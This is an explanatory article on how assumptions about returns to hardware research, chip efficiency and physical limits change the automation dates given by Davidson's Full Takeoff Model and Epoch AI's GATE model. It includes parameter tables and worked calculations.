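# How assumptions about hardware research and physical limits change modeled dates of AI automation

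## What do the models calculate, and where does computer hardware enter?

Forecasters have used tools from growth economics to estimate when artificial intelligence could do nearly all human work. Their models simulate the world economy year by year. Companies spend money on chips and research, which yields more computation and better algorithms. Larger training runs use these to produce AI systems that can take over more tasks. Output rises as a result, and part of the extra output goes back into chips and research. Each simulation gives the year in which AI could do every task under consideration and a measure of how quickly the last stretch of automation happened. Computer hardware enters the models through assumptions about how much computation a dollar buys today, how fast research improves that figure, and how far it can improve before reaching physical limits.

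Anyone can run two of these models in a web browser. Davidson (2023) set out the first, the Full Takeoff Model, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in computing and AI, wrote the code, ran the simulations and introduced the public version in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI later built the second, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). *GATE* (2025) gives its equations and default settings.

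### Effective compute

Both models boil AI progress down to one quantity, effective compute. The unit of physical computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with half the operations is worth as much as a second set of chips, so the models multiply the two:

effective compute = physical computation × efficiency of the algorithms

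The second factor is not small. The studies that Epoch AI cites find that the computation needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. For the largest training run in the world, Davidson splits the physical part further, into money and what the money buys:

effective compute in the largest run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

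GATE represents hardware progress, the middle term, as hardware efficiency (H), measured in FLOP per year per dollar. H starts at 10^18, roughly the value for an Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs $30,000 to $40,000.

Better chips and better algorithms affect the economy differently, even when they multiply effective compute by the same factor. A new algorithm improves every chip already in the data centres, while a new chip design improves only the chips people buy from then on. Older chips keep their old efficiency until they fail or become obsolete, which happens to about 30% of them a year in GATE, so a sudden jump in H takes some years to have its full effect. The simulated economy can't avoid this delay simply by buying chips faster, because Epoch AI makes the cost of new computing capacity rise more than proportionally with the rate of purchase.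 This represents the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory and the limits on how quickly suppliers can expand. Waste heat separately limits how much computation the Earth can host in a year, but that limit is very distant.

A single index of this kind omits some factors, including some that concern hardware. Chips in very large training runs must exchange data constantly, and Epoch AI cites work suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. A chip with a low price per operation would be less useful in such a run than its FLOP per dollar implies. Both models also omit the supply of training data.

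### Who decides the spending

The two models differ in what determines spending. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending follows growth rates that Davidson chose in advance, with one set for before and one for after a "wake-up", the point at which investors and governments recognise what AI is worth. Davidson places the wake-up where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. ("Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could make it within a year if they gave it priority.) The human labour and equipment used in hardware research grow at about 4% a year before the wake-up and about 17% a year after it. Annual growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25%. After the wake-up, world spending on AI chips doubles roughly every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run rises steeply until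 it reaches a cap.

Davidson based these rates on loose historical parallels, including semiconductor revenues, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. The rates are guesses about how an industry behaves when demand for its product surges. Davidson calls the treatment of investment "hacky", and the model does not calculate whether the investment would be profitable.

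In *GATE*, a single imaginary planner runs the world economy and each year divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner also divides the available computation between training new AI systems and running existing ones. It maximizes the discounted welfare that people get from consumption, summed over all future years. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows exactly how much effective compute will automate which tasks, so it invests heavily long before AI generates any income. With the default settings, it puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development from the start. Epoch AI describes this result as unrealistic in its announcement of *GATE* (2025). Two optional settings restrain the planner's investment. One adds uncertainty about whether full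 automation is possible. The other lowers the apparent return on research, because real firms capture only part of the benefit of what they discover.

Because of this difference, the same change to a hardware assumption can move the two models' dates by different amounts, and neither result need be a mistake. Suppose hardware research turns out to be less productive than expected. In the Full Takeoff Model, the assumed growth rates stay the same, so effective compute is lower more or less mechanically, with some further delay if the wake-up comes later. In GATE, the planner may respond by moving money from chip research to algorithms, to buying more existing chips, or back into consumption. The new date then reflects both the worse hardware and the changed plan.

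The models also differ in how AI feeds back into research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions in Davidson's version, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, so AI that automates tasks can do research as well as ordinary work. In GATE, research depends on spending, and AI speeds it up only by making the economy richer.

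### From effective compute to automated tasks

The models need a rule for how much of the world's work an AI system can do with a given amount of effective compute. Epoch AI uses a simple rule with three settings. The first is the share of tasks that machines can already do, 10% by default. The second is the training requirement, T, which is the effective compute at which AI can do everything. Its default is 10^36.5 FLOP, and it can range from 10^33 to 10^41. The third is the effective FLOP gap, the distance between the point where automation starts to rise and the point where it is complete. Both models measure such distances in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten.

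Below the start of the gap, the share of automated tasks stays at 10%. Above T it is 100%. In between it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of effective compute:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (OOMs travelled into the gap ÷ total OOMs in the gap)

GATE's appendix on inputs gives the default gap as a fraction, 0.55, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of the simulation, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the training requirement. (One heading in the same appendix has 0.52 instead.) That distance is 10.8 OOMs, so the gap is about 5.9 OOMs and automation begins to rise at about 10^30.6. From there, each factor of ten in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points. Automation reaches 20% of tasks at about 10^31.2 and 50% at about 10^33.2. These intermediate values are calculated from the published defaults.

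In GATE, a system can also make up for less training by working longer on a problem, or by trying many answers and keeping the best. With the default settings, this extra running time can replace up to 2.5 OOMs of training, so a run of 10^34 effective FLOP could in principle cover every task, though the hardest ones would take a lot of computation to perform. This substitution shifts the whole scale by a constant amount without changing its slope.

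The Full Takeoff Model uses the same idea with other numbers.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What sets spending | Assumed growth rates, higher after the wake-up | A planner with foresight |
| Tasks counted | Cognitive tasks | All labour tasks |
| Training requirement | 10^36 FLOP (best guess) | 10^36.5 FLOP (default) |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs, measured from 20% automation | About 5.9 OOMs, measured from the initial 10% |
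| Baseline for algorithms | 2020 | Start of 2025 |

Both training requirements in the last row come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which used analogies with the human brain and evolution to estimate the computation needed with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI keeps Cotra's number but sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. Taken literally, this leaves out about five years of algorithmic progress, or perhaps 2 OOMs at the recent pace of 0.4 OOMs a year. That is small compared with the allowed range of 8 OOMs, but it is a reason not to compare the two models' dates as if they measured the same thing.

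### The research equation

What remains is to say how research money turns into better chips. GATE does this with a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the productivity of whole economies:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (yearly spending on hardware research)^λ

A second equation of the same form, with its own constants, governs the efficiency of algorithms.

The exponent λ (lambda) on spending measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to the amount spent in a given year. If λ were 1, doubling the budget would double the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the budget multiplies the growth rate by the square root of two, about 1.4. The effect is smaller because researchers duplicate one another's work and extra money can't immediately increase the supply of skilled people.

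The exponent φ (phi) on H describes how much harder research gets as the easy improvements run out. With φ at 0.5 and an unchanged budget, each doubling of hardware efficiency divides the growth rate by 1.4. A φ of zero would mean that progress never gets harder, and a negative value would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. In both models hardware research gets harder, so progress slows steadily unless the budget grows.

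The remaining constant, θ (theta), is only a scaling factor, chosen so that the equation reproduces today's rate of progress once the other values are set. Epoch AI calculates it by solving the equation for θ using current growth, efficiency and spending. Anyone who changes an exponent therefore has to decide whether to recalculate θ as well, and that choice can change the result a good deal.

From the equation follows a useful ratio. Growth in H holds steady only if the push from rising budgets exactly offsets the drag from rising difficulty, which happens when

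growth rate of H = (λ ÷ φ) × growth rate of research spending

The ratio λ/φ, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Davidson puts it at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for algorithms, measuring input by cumulative spending rather than the yearly budget. How quickly a budget increase takes effect depends on λ alone, so two pairs of exponents with the same ratio can give quite different progress over the next ten or twenty years.

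GATE adds one more element, a factor that shrinks towards zero as H approaches an assumed physical ceiling.

### From orders of magnitude to years

Because effective compute is a product, its growth rate is a sum:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + growth of hardware efficiency + growth of spending on chips

The sum is exact for continuously compounded growth rates but not for ordinary yearly percentages. The full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, which expands on Davidson's summary, gives an example in which spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. These rates add up to 110%, so effective compute triples every year, a gain of 0.48 OOMs. At that pace, a system that needs a million times (6 OOMs) more effective compute than a weaker one arrives about 13 years later. In GATE, the sum holds once the stock of chips is growing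 steadily. Just after H changes, it overstates the effect because the old chips are still running.

Turned round, the same sum gives a quick conversion from hardware assumptions to dates. If some change leaves the world x OOMs short of the effective compute it would otherwise have had, the automation date slips by about

x ÷ (OOMs gained per year)

At an illustrative pace of 1 order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a training run that has to grow by 10 OOMs reaches the required size in ten years. If chips at the end of that time are ten times less efficient than expected, the date slips by one year. If they are half as efficient as expected, a shortfall of 0.3 OOMs, the date slips by less than four months.

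One OOM a year is also about the actual rate in the decade before Davidson's report. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* attributes about 0.5 OOMs a year to higher spending, 0.4 to better algorithms and only 0.1, a tenth of the total, to cheaper computation. If hardware efficiency had stopped improving while the other two continued at the same rates, ten OOMs of growth would have taken a little over eleven years instead of ten.

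This calculation holds everything else fixed, and it should divide by the growth rate near the automation date, since that is when the world has to make up the shortfall. If AI has by then sped up growth to several OOMs a year, a missing factor of ten delays automation by only a few months. If budgets have reached their limits and growth has slowed, the delay may be three or four years. Davidson's scenarios in the Open Philanthropy report give a rough check. They put full automation in 2038 with a training requirement of 10^33 FLOP, in 2044 with 10^36 and in 2050 with 10^39. Six years for every 3 OOMs implies average growth of about half an OOM a year, but Davidson also widened the effective FLOP gap from one scenario to the next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training requirement.

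### What the dates are for

The best-known figure from this work is Davidson's median date of about 2043 for when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. It comes from 10,000 simulations, each with a different random draw of the assumptions. A tenth of the simulations reached that point before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100. The median takeoff, the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, was about three years. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different medians, 2045 and 3.6 years. Cotra's earlier framework gave 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because his model allows for larger training budgets, AI that speeds up its own development, and the use of abundant running time in place of training.

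All of this is a 2023 forecast based on even older inputs. The largest training run in Davidson's July 2022 notes used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while GATE starts from one more than ten times as large. GATE, the newer model, gives a similar or earlier period. According to Epoch AI, even conservative settings for the returns to research give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades of 2025. That is close to Davidson's median, and less conservative settings would bring the date forward. The comparison is loose, however, because automating most tasks is a lower bar than automating all of them.

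Epoch AI's guide to GATE describes the model's dates as conditional forecasts, which hold only if its assumptions do, rather than as Epoch AI's own predictions. The guide recommends the model for studying the broad, qualitative dynamics of automation and rates the exact quantities as much less reliable. A model can still be useful for comparing hardware assumptions even if it gets the year wrong. If it has the main connections right, it can help show whether a tenfold change in chip efficiency matters more or less than a tenfold change in algorithms.

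GATE works in one-year steps, so a difference of a few months between two simulations may just be rounding. The program also searches for the planner's best plan by trial and improvement, over five choices a year for about 160 years, and sometimes stops at a plan that is not the best. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and check whether it still appears.

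## How are the hardware assumptions set, and what is held fixed when one changes?

Modelers infer λ, φ and θ from the history of chip prices and research budgets, so the values depend on which chips, budgets and years they choose. Davidson estimated the returns to hardware research, and Epoch AI later combined that estimate with one from computer chess to derive most of GATE's hardware settings.

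### Davidson's estimate of the returns

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates the returns to research, r, with a simple rule:

r = growth rate of FLOP per dollar ÷ growth rate of cumulative research spending

The spending series comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper on research productivity by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Davidson used its figures for semiconductor research (including equipment), extended them beyond 2015 at their recent growth rate, and corrected for inflation. For output, Davidson took FLOP-per-dollar values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an appendix to Cotra's report. A fourth estimate uses Epoch AI's data on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computation.

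| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

These are continuous growth rates, so 28% means a doubling about every two and a half years. Davidson used the GPU figure, 5.2, as the best guess for the present. The true value could be higher if research returns to its longer-run performance, or lower if conditions are now worse than they were between 2008 and 2018. The other rows range from 4.3 to 7.1.

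The table shows that r fell after 2008, which is a reason for caution about treating it as constant. Had r stayed at 7.1, the slower growth of spending would have cut the growth of FLOP per dollar from 61% to about 38%, but that growth actually fell to 23%. A constant r therefore explains about 60% of the slowdown. Davidson regards even this partial success as some reason to prefer the method to simply extending the old trend. The report does not examine the engineering question of how much further current chip technology can go.

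The result also depends on what counts as hardware research. Davidson used the whole semiconductor industry, which spent roughly $70 to $80 billion a year on research. Research budgets for a narrower category, chips designed for AI, have probably grown faster, which would make r smaller. A wider category, computing and electronics, has research spending of perhaps $400 billion a year, and chip designers rely on its discoveries in the long run. Davidson thinks the narrow category matters more over short periods and the wide one over long periods.

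The estimate of r depends heavily on whose research spending is counted. Nvidia's research spending grew at 14% a year from 2005 to 2021, according to its accounts. Dividing the 28% growth of GPU price-performance by 14% gives an r of 2. That is too low, since Nvidia's chips also improved because of work by manufacturers such as TSMC, whose research budget has grown by only 4 to 5% a year. But it suggests that the range of 4.3 to 7.1 understates the uncertainty, because all four estimates in the table use the same industry-wide spending series and differ only in the period and chips they cover.

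Davidson also attributes every improvement in FLOP per dollar to research. A price cut from larger production runs or a smaller profit margin would count as a result of research, and a price rise from a shortage would count against research.

### Newer figures for FLOP per dollar

*Trends in GPU price performance*, the study behind the GPU row, covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Across all of them, FLOP per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. It doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs and every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used. With the same 5.4% growth in spending, these subgroups would give r values of about 4.4 and 6.2.

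Progress has been faster since then. Epoch AI calculated the average performance per dollar of AI chips in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, weighting each chip by its share of spending and correcting for inflation. The average rose by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. This is a continuous growth rate of 40% a year, compared with the 27.5% that GATE assumes at the start of 2025.

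The two studies measure somewhat different things. An average weighted by spending rises both when a better chip comes out and when buyers switch from old chips to new ones, and Nvidia's expensive hardware dominates it. In one respect, this average is closer to H, which in GATE describes the chips people buy in a given year. But twelve quarters is a short record, and some sources of recent gains may not last. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia added features specifically for AI, including 16-bit arithmetic circuits and Tensor Cores, and calls this kind of specialization a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily".

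Faster progress may reflect larger research budgets rather than higher returns to research. If cumulative spending still grew at 5.4%, the new rate would imply an r of about 7.4. If it grew at 7.7%, r would be 5.2 again. Using the 19% annual growth of Nvidia's research spending between 2016 and 2021, r would be about 2. Without a matching series for research spending, the new figures are evidence about today's rate of progress, but much weaker evidence about λ or φ.

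### GATE's settings

Epoch AI gives a default for each part of the research equation and a range within which users can change it. Users can also adjust the ceiling and the starting level of spending, which later sections cover. The software defaults are included here for comparison.

| | Hardware default | Hardware range | Software default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting efficiency | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar | 10^17 to 10^19 | 1, by definition |
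| Starting growth | 27.5% a year | (used to calculate θ) | 70% a year |
| Spending exponent, λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Difficulty exponent, φ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.32 |
| Productivity constant, θ | 0.192 | 0.001 to 1,000 | 0.0307 |

The value of λ for chips is derived from an estimate for chess software. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to human labor, and found an exponent of about 0.4. Epoch AI used the same number for hardware because Stockfish had by far the best data. However, GATE's equation applies the exponent to spending, and a larger budget does not buy proportionally more labor. Epoch AI assumes that 10% more money yields about 3.5% more labor, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14.

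For φ, Epoch AI divided 0.4 by Davidson's returns of 5.2, which gives 0.0769.

That leaves θ. With hardware research spending of $100 billion a year at the start, the calculation is:

θ = starting growth × H^φ ÷ spending^λ

θ = 0.275 × (10^18)^0.0769 ÷ (10^11)^0.14

θ = 0.275 × 24.2 ÷ 34.7 = 0.192

The 27.5% is almost exactly the rate for all GPUs in the older data. Replacing it with the 40% from 2023 to 2025, while holding everything else fixed, would raise θ to about 0.28.

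The GATE paper's tables and text disagree on some of these settings. For hardware λ, the table gives a lower limit of 0.0625, but the text gives 0.25. The text's figure is probably the exponent for labor, which becomes 0.0625 when multiplied by the conversion factor, also 0.25. For software λ, the table gives a default of 0.0625 and a lower limit of 0.14. Epoch AI seems to have swapped the two, since the text uses 0.14 as the default and calculates θ with it. For software φ, the table gives a lower limit of 0.1, but the text gives an uncertainty of about a factor of ten, which would put the lower limit near 0.03 if that applies in both directions.

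The ranges for λ and φ also give a far wider spread of returns than the evidence does. Varying λ across its range with φ at its default gives returns from 0.8 to 13, and varying φ with λ at its default gives returns from 0.14 to 14. Davidson's four estimates differ by a factor of less than two. A result from the far end of either range therefore depends on returns quite unlike those of the past fifty years of chip research.

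### Returns to money or returns to researchers?

Epoch AI calculates φ by dividing the exponent for researchers, 0.4, by Davidson's returns, but then runs the model with the exponent for money, 0.14. Because of this mismatch, the returns to hardware spending in GATE are 0.14 divided by a φ of 0.0769, or about 1.8, roughly a third of the 5.2 that Epoch AI cites. The mismatch also reduces the returns to software research from 1.25 to about 0.44. Both fall by the same factor, so the returns to hardware are still about four times those to software.

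Leaving the ceiling aside, hardware research budgets would have to grow by about 15% a year to keep efficiency growing at 27.5% if returns are 1.8, but only by about 5% a year if returns are 5.2.

A reasonable argument supports the lower number, 1.8. Suppose each doubling of research *labor* led to 5.2 doublings of efficiency. If a budget increase went largely into higher pay for the same engineers, the returns to money would be lower, and Epoch AI's factor of 0.35 would reduce the 5.2 to 1.8. It seems plausible that the money would go largely into pay in GATE, where the planner can multiply the research budget much faster than universities can train chip designers. Epoch AI also notes that users worried about shortages of skilled people can lower λ to get more conservative results.

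Davidson's 5.2 already measures returns to money. The spending series includes whatever companies paid in higher salaries, so the historical returns already reflect that loss, and multiplying by Epoch AI's conversion factor of 0.35 counts it twice. Davidson assumes elsewhere in the report that real research salaries rise by about 2% a year. Subtracting 2 points from the 5.4% growth in spending leaves 3.4% growth in the number of researchers, which would put the returns to researchers at about 8 instead of 5.2. Epoch AI's conversion would then give returns to money of about 2.9.

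The hardware default therefore looks more like an inconsistency than a fair conversion, although it builds in some caution about sudden increases in spending. The conversion is easier to justify for software, where Epoch AI takes both the exponent of 0.4 and the returns of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. If both numbers refer to labor, 0.44 is a legitimate estimate of the returns to money.

To keep λ at 0.14 and restore Davidson's hardware returns, a user needs a φ of 0.14 ÷ 5.2, or 0.0269. But because of θ, changing φ alone would produce a very strange simulation.

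### Why changing an exponent can change today's growth

Consider first a user who raises λ from 0.14 to 0.25, to see what happens if research responds more strongly to money. Spending enters the equation in dollars, so its starting value is 10^11. If θ stays at 0.192, the change multiplies the starting growth rate by

(10^11)^(0.25 − 0.14) = 10^1.21 ≈ 16

Hardware efficiency would then grow at a rate of about 446% a year, fast enough to double in eight weeks, before any increase in research spending.

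This jump is an artifact of the units used for spending. If Epoch AI had expressed spending in billions of dollars, the starting value would have been 100, and the same change in λ would have multiplied growth by only 1.7. The choice of units has no bearing on chip research, so a simulation that holds θ fixed can't be a good test of the effect of λ.

Resetting θ removes the problem. The user puts the new exponents into the calculation above and solves again for the θ that gives 27.5%. It comes to the same thing to write the equation in terms of changes since the start:

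growth rate of H = 27.5% × (H ÷ starting H)^(−φ) × (spending ÷ starting spending)^λ

This leaves out the ceiling factor, which equals 1 at the start. Both ratios also equal 1 then, so growth begins at 27.5% whatever the exponents are. A higher λ now affects growth only when budgets change. A tenfold increase in spending would immediately raise growth to about 38% with λ at 0.14, and to about 49% with λ at 0.25.

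The next table applies both methods to several changes. The figures come from the research equation alone, not from the full GATE model.

| Change to the defaults | Returns, λ ÷ φ | Starting growth if θ stays at 0.192 | θ that restores 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 27.5% | 0.192 |
| λ = 0.25 | 3.3 | 446% | 0.012 |
| λ = 0.0625 | 0.8 | 3.9% | 1.37 |
| φ = 0.0269 | 5.2 | 218% | 0.024 |
| λ = 0.25 and φ = 0.137 | 1.8 | 37% | 0.14 |

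The fourth row corrects for the mismatch between money and researchers. If θ is held fixed, the correction makes hardware progress eight times as fast from the first day, an effect unrelated to Davidson's evidence. Resetting θ makes progress start at the usual rate, and the correction then reduces how much it slows as the easy improvements run out.

In the last row, both exponents rise together and the returns stay at 1.8. This is the right test for someone who accepts a given estimate of the returns but is unsure how quickly a larger budget takes effect. Davidson argues similarly that past data mostly constrain the combined effect of the two exponents in the Full Takeoff Model, so a modeler who assumes that researchers duplicate more of one another's work has to raise r to compensate. Changing λ alone also changes the returns, so the model no longer fits past data even after θ is reset.

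Resetting θ makes sense for most questions, since today's rate of progress is one of the few quantities here that researchers have measured. Changing θ by itself is useful when that measurement is in doubt, as it is now after the fast progress of 2023 to 2025.

### What the two models hold fixed

Epoch AI lists θ as a separate setting in GATE, alongside λ and φ. Users can change settings one at a time or choose a ready-made set, such as the median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile values. This suggests that the online sandbox keeps θ fixed when a user changes an exponent, but the description of the settings does not confirm this.

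A user can check whether the program resets θ by raising λ from 0.14 to 0.25 and comparing the first year of hardware progress with the default run. The planner may spend more than $100 billion in that year, so growth need not be exactly 27.5% in either run. With spending of $1 trillion in both runs, raising λ would multiply growth by about 1.3 if the program resets θ and by about 21 if it does not.

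The permitted range of θ, from 0.001 to 1,000, is too narrow for large values of λ, although Epoch AI says it set wide limits because different exponents can require a very different constant. With φ at its default, restoring growth of 27.5% requires a θ below 0.001 for any λ above about 0.35, and a θ of about 7 × 10^−11 when λ is 1, its maximum. So unless the program adjusts θ itself, a user cannot combine most of the permitted values of λ with today's rate of progress. Varying θ across its whole range with the exponents fixed is not informative either, since starting growth would run from about 0.1% to more than 100,000% a year.

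The Full Takeoff Model avoids the problem with units because Davidson's rule has no θ. Growth in FLOP per dollar is r times the growth of cumulative research spending, and that growth rate is the same whether spending is measured in dollars or billions of dollars. But the rule does not hold today's rate of progress fixed when r changes, either. If cumulative spending grows at 5.4%, raising r from 5.2 to 7.1 immediately increases the growth of FLOP per dollar from 28% to 38%.

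"Higher returns to hardware research" can therefore mean different things in the two models. In the Full Takeoff Model, part of the effect comes from faster progress in the first year. In GATE, if θ is reset, growth at the starting budget does not change and the whole effect comes later. If θ is held fixed, an enormous and arbitrary jump at the start may outweigh every other effect.

According to the instructions for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, its sensitivity analysis moves one parameter at a time between a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, and keeps all the others at their best guesses. This leaves out the compensating change that Davidson recommends. The model has a separate parameter for duplicated research effort, as Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy explains, and lowering it without raising r also means assuming that hardware research has been less productive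 than the historical data imply. The model's random simulations, in which the conservative and aggressive values mark the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, partly address this problem. Users can specify correlations between parameters, so that some combinations come up more often than others.

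## How far do the returns to hardware research move the automation date?

If chips start from today's rate of progress, plausible changes in the returns to hardware research move an automation date about ten years away by one to six months. The same changes move a date thirty years away by roughly one to four years. These are rough estimates that convert differences in effective compute into time at 1 OOM a year, and they cover only the years before AI does much of the research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, that period ends when AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks, or somewhat more after accounting for bottlenecks.

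### The long-run rule

If research spending grows at a steady rate g, the research equation implies:

proportional change per year in the growth rate of H = λ × g − φ × growth rate of H

When H is growing slowly, the first term is larger and progress accelerates. When H is growing fast, the second term is larger and progress slows. Growth settles where the terms are equal:

long-run growth of H = (λ ÷ φ) × g = returns × growth of research spending

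In the summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives an example with returns of 5. If research spending grows at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar eventually grows at 5 × 17% = 85% a year and doubles about every ten months. With GATE's default returns of 1.8, the same spending growth would increase FLOP per dollar by 31% a year, barely above the 27.5% at which GATE's simulations start.

The rule gives the long-run growth rate, which takes decades to reach. If growth ran at that rate from the start, ten years at 85% would make chips almost 5,000 times as efficient (3.7 OOMs), compared with about 22 times (1.3 OOMs) at 31%.

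### Why faster spending takes years to show up

Davidson's returns apply to cumulative spending, which is all the money companies have ever spent on hardware research. When budgets have grown at 5% a year for a long time, this total equals about twenty years of the current budget, so another year of research adds about 5%. If budget growth suddenly jumps to 17% a year, the first larger budgets are still small compared with the total.

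The next table follows this through for returns of 5, ignoring duplicated research.

| Years after the switch to 17% | Yearly budget, relative to the start | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 7.7% | 38% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 10.5% | 53% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 13.0% | 65% |
| 20 | 30 | 15.7% | 79% |

In Davidson's spreadsheet, cumulative spending growth passes 10% only after about eight years. In the continuous version used for the table, it passes 10% a little after seven. Over the first ten years, FLOP per dollar improves by 1.8 OOMs, compared with 1.1 if budgets had kept growing at 5%. The faster spending therefore brings the automation date forward by about nine months at 1 OOM a year. An immediate jump to 85% growth would have brought it forward by more than two and a half years.

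Growth is still short of 85% after twenty years, and budgets probably can't grow at 17% for much longer than that. The *Takeoff speeds report* caps hardware research at 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion a year, which budgets growing at 17% would reach in roughly twenty years. The summary gives a lower cap of 1%, which they would reach in about fifteen years at today's level of output. Once budgets hit the cap, they can grow only as fast as the economy, so human spending alone never produces the 85% in Davidson's example unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

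Davidson worries that this slow response is too conservative, because companies might raise their budgets in one jump when they recognise what AI is worth. If they doubled their research spending overnight, cumulative spending growth would rise from 5% to 10% immediately instead of over seven or eight years. But Davidson doubts that the research sector could use that much extra money well so quickly.

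The same reasoning led Davidson to predict that hardware progress would keep slowing during the 2020s, until the wake-up. Growth in yearly budgets had fallen from about 10% to 4 to 5%, so growth in cumulative spending was still slowing. The 40% annual growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025 doesn't fit that prediction well, though the measure differs from Davidson's and the wake-up may already have begun. The *Takeoff speeds report* also says that growth in cumulative spending on AI chips may be speeding up while industry-wide growth slows.

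### Solving the research equation

GATE's equation uses the yearly budget rather than cumulative spending, but it produces the same kind of delay. With steady spending growth and no ceiling, it has an exact solution. Write H0 for today's hardware efficiency and g0 for today's growth rate. After t years, spending is e^(gt) times its starting level, so the version of the equation that keeps today's growth rate fixed becomes:

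growth rate of H = g0 × (H ÷ H0)^(−φ) × e^(λgt)

Multiplying both sides by φ × (H ÷ H0)^φ brings everything that involves H to the left. By the chain rule, the left side is then the yearly change in (H ÷ H0)^φ:

yearly change in (H ÷ H0)^φ = φ × g0 × e^(λgt)

The right side now depends only on time, so it is easy to add up over t years. Since (H ÷ H0)^φ starts at 1, the result is:

(H ÷ H0)^φ = 1 + φ × g0 × (e^(λgt) − 1) ÷ (λg)

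Taking logarithms and dividing by φ gives the improvement in H:

ln(H ÷ H0) = (1 ÷ φ) × ln[1 + φ × g0 × (e^(λgt) − 1) ÷ (λg)]

Dividing by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, converts the answer to OOMs.

The term (e^(λgt) − 1) ÷ (λg) is the amount of research done, measured in years of research at today's pace. With spending growth of 17%, the budget rises from $100 billion to about $550 billion after ten years. Because GATE's λ is only 0.14, the larger budget raises the pace of research by only 27%, and the ten years deliver about 11.3 years' worth of research at today's pace.

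With GATE's default φ of 0.0769, the rest of the calculation is:

φ × g0 × 11.3 = 0.0769 × 0.275 × 11.3 = 0.239

ln(1.239) ÷ 0.0769 = 2.78

2.78 ÷ 2.303 = 1.21 OOMs

Chips become about 16 times as efficient. If difficulty rises much faster, with φ at 0.2, the same steps give 0.621, then 2.42, then 1.05 OOMs, and chips become about 11 times as efficient. The difference is 0.16 OOMs, or about two months of growth at 1 OOM a year.

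### Ten years and thirty years

The next table extends the calculation to longer periods and adds a φ of 0.0269, which restores Davidson's returns of 5.2. In every row, λ is 0.14, spending grows at 17%, and H initially grows at 27.5%.

| φ | Returns | Long-run growth of H | Gain after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0269 | 5.2 | 88% | 1.30 OOMs | 2.80 OOMs | 4.53 OOMs |
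| 0.0769 | 1.8 | 31% | 1.21 OOMs | 2.44 OOMs | 3.70 OOMs |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 12% | 1.05 OOMs | 1.91 OOMs | 2.66 OOMs |

Raising φ from the default to 0.2 delays an automation date ten years away by about two months, one twenty years away by six months and one thirty years away by a year. Lowering φ to 0.0269 brings the date forward by about one, four and ten months in the same three cases. Raising φ to 1, the highest value that GATE allows, still leaves a gain of 0.61 OOMs after ten years and delays a date ten years away by about seven months.

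The effect is small at first because φ affects growth only through progress that has already happened. All three rows start at the same growth rate, but the rates are 32%, 28% and 22% after ten years and 42%, 29% and 16% after thirty. The gap in efficiency is the sum of these differences over time, so in the early years it grows roughly with the square of the time.

The delays are longer if effective compute grows more slowly than 1 OOM a year. In Davidson's simple calculation for Open Philanthropy, which leaves out any help from AI, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year after the wake-up, then by about 0.4 once the share of AI chips used for a single run reaches its cap. At 0.4 OOMs a year, raising φ to 0.2 causes a delay of about five months after ten years and more than two and a half years after thirty.

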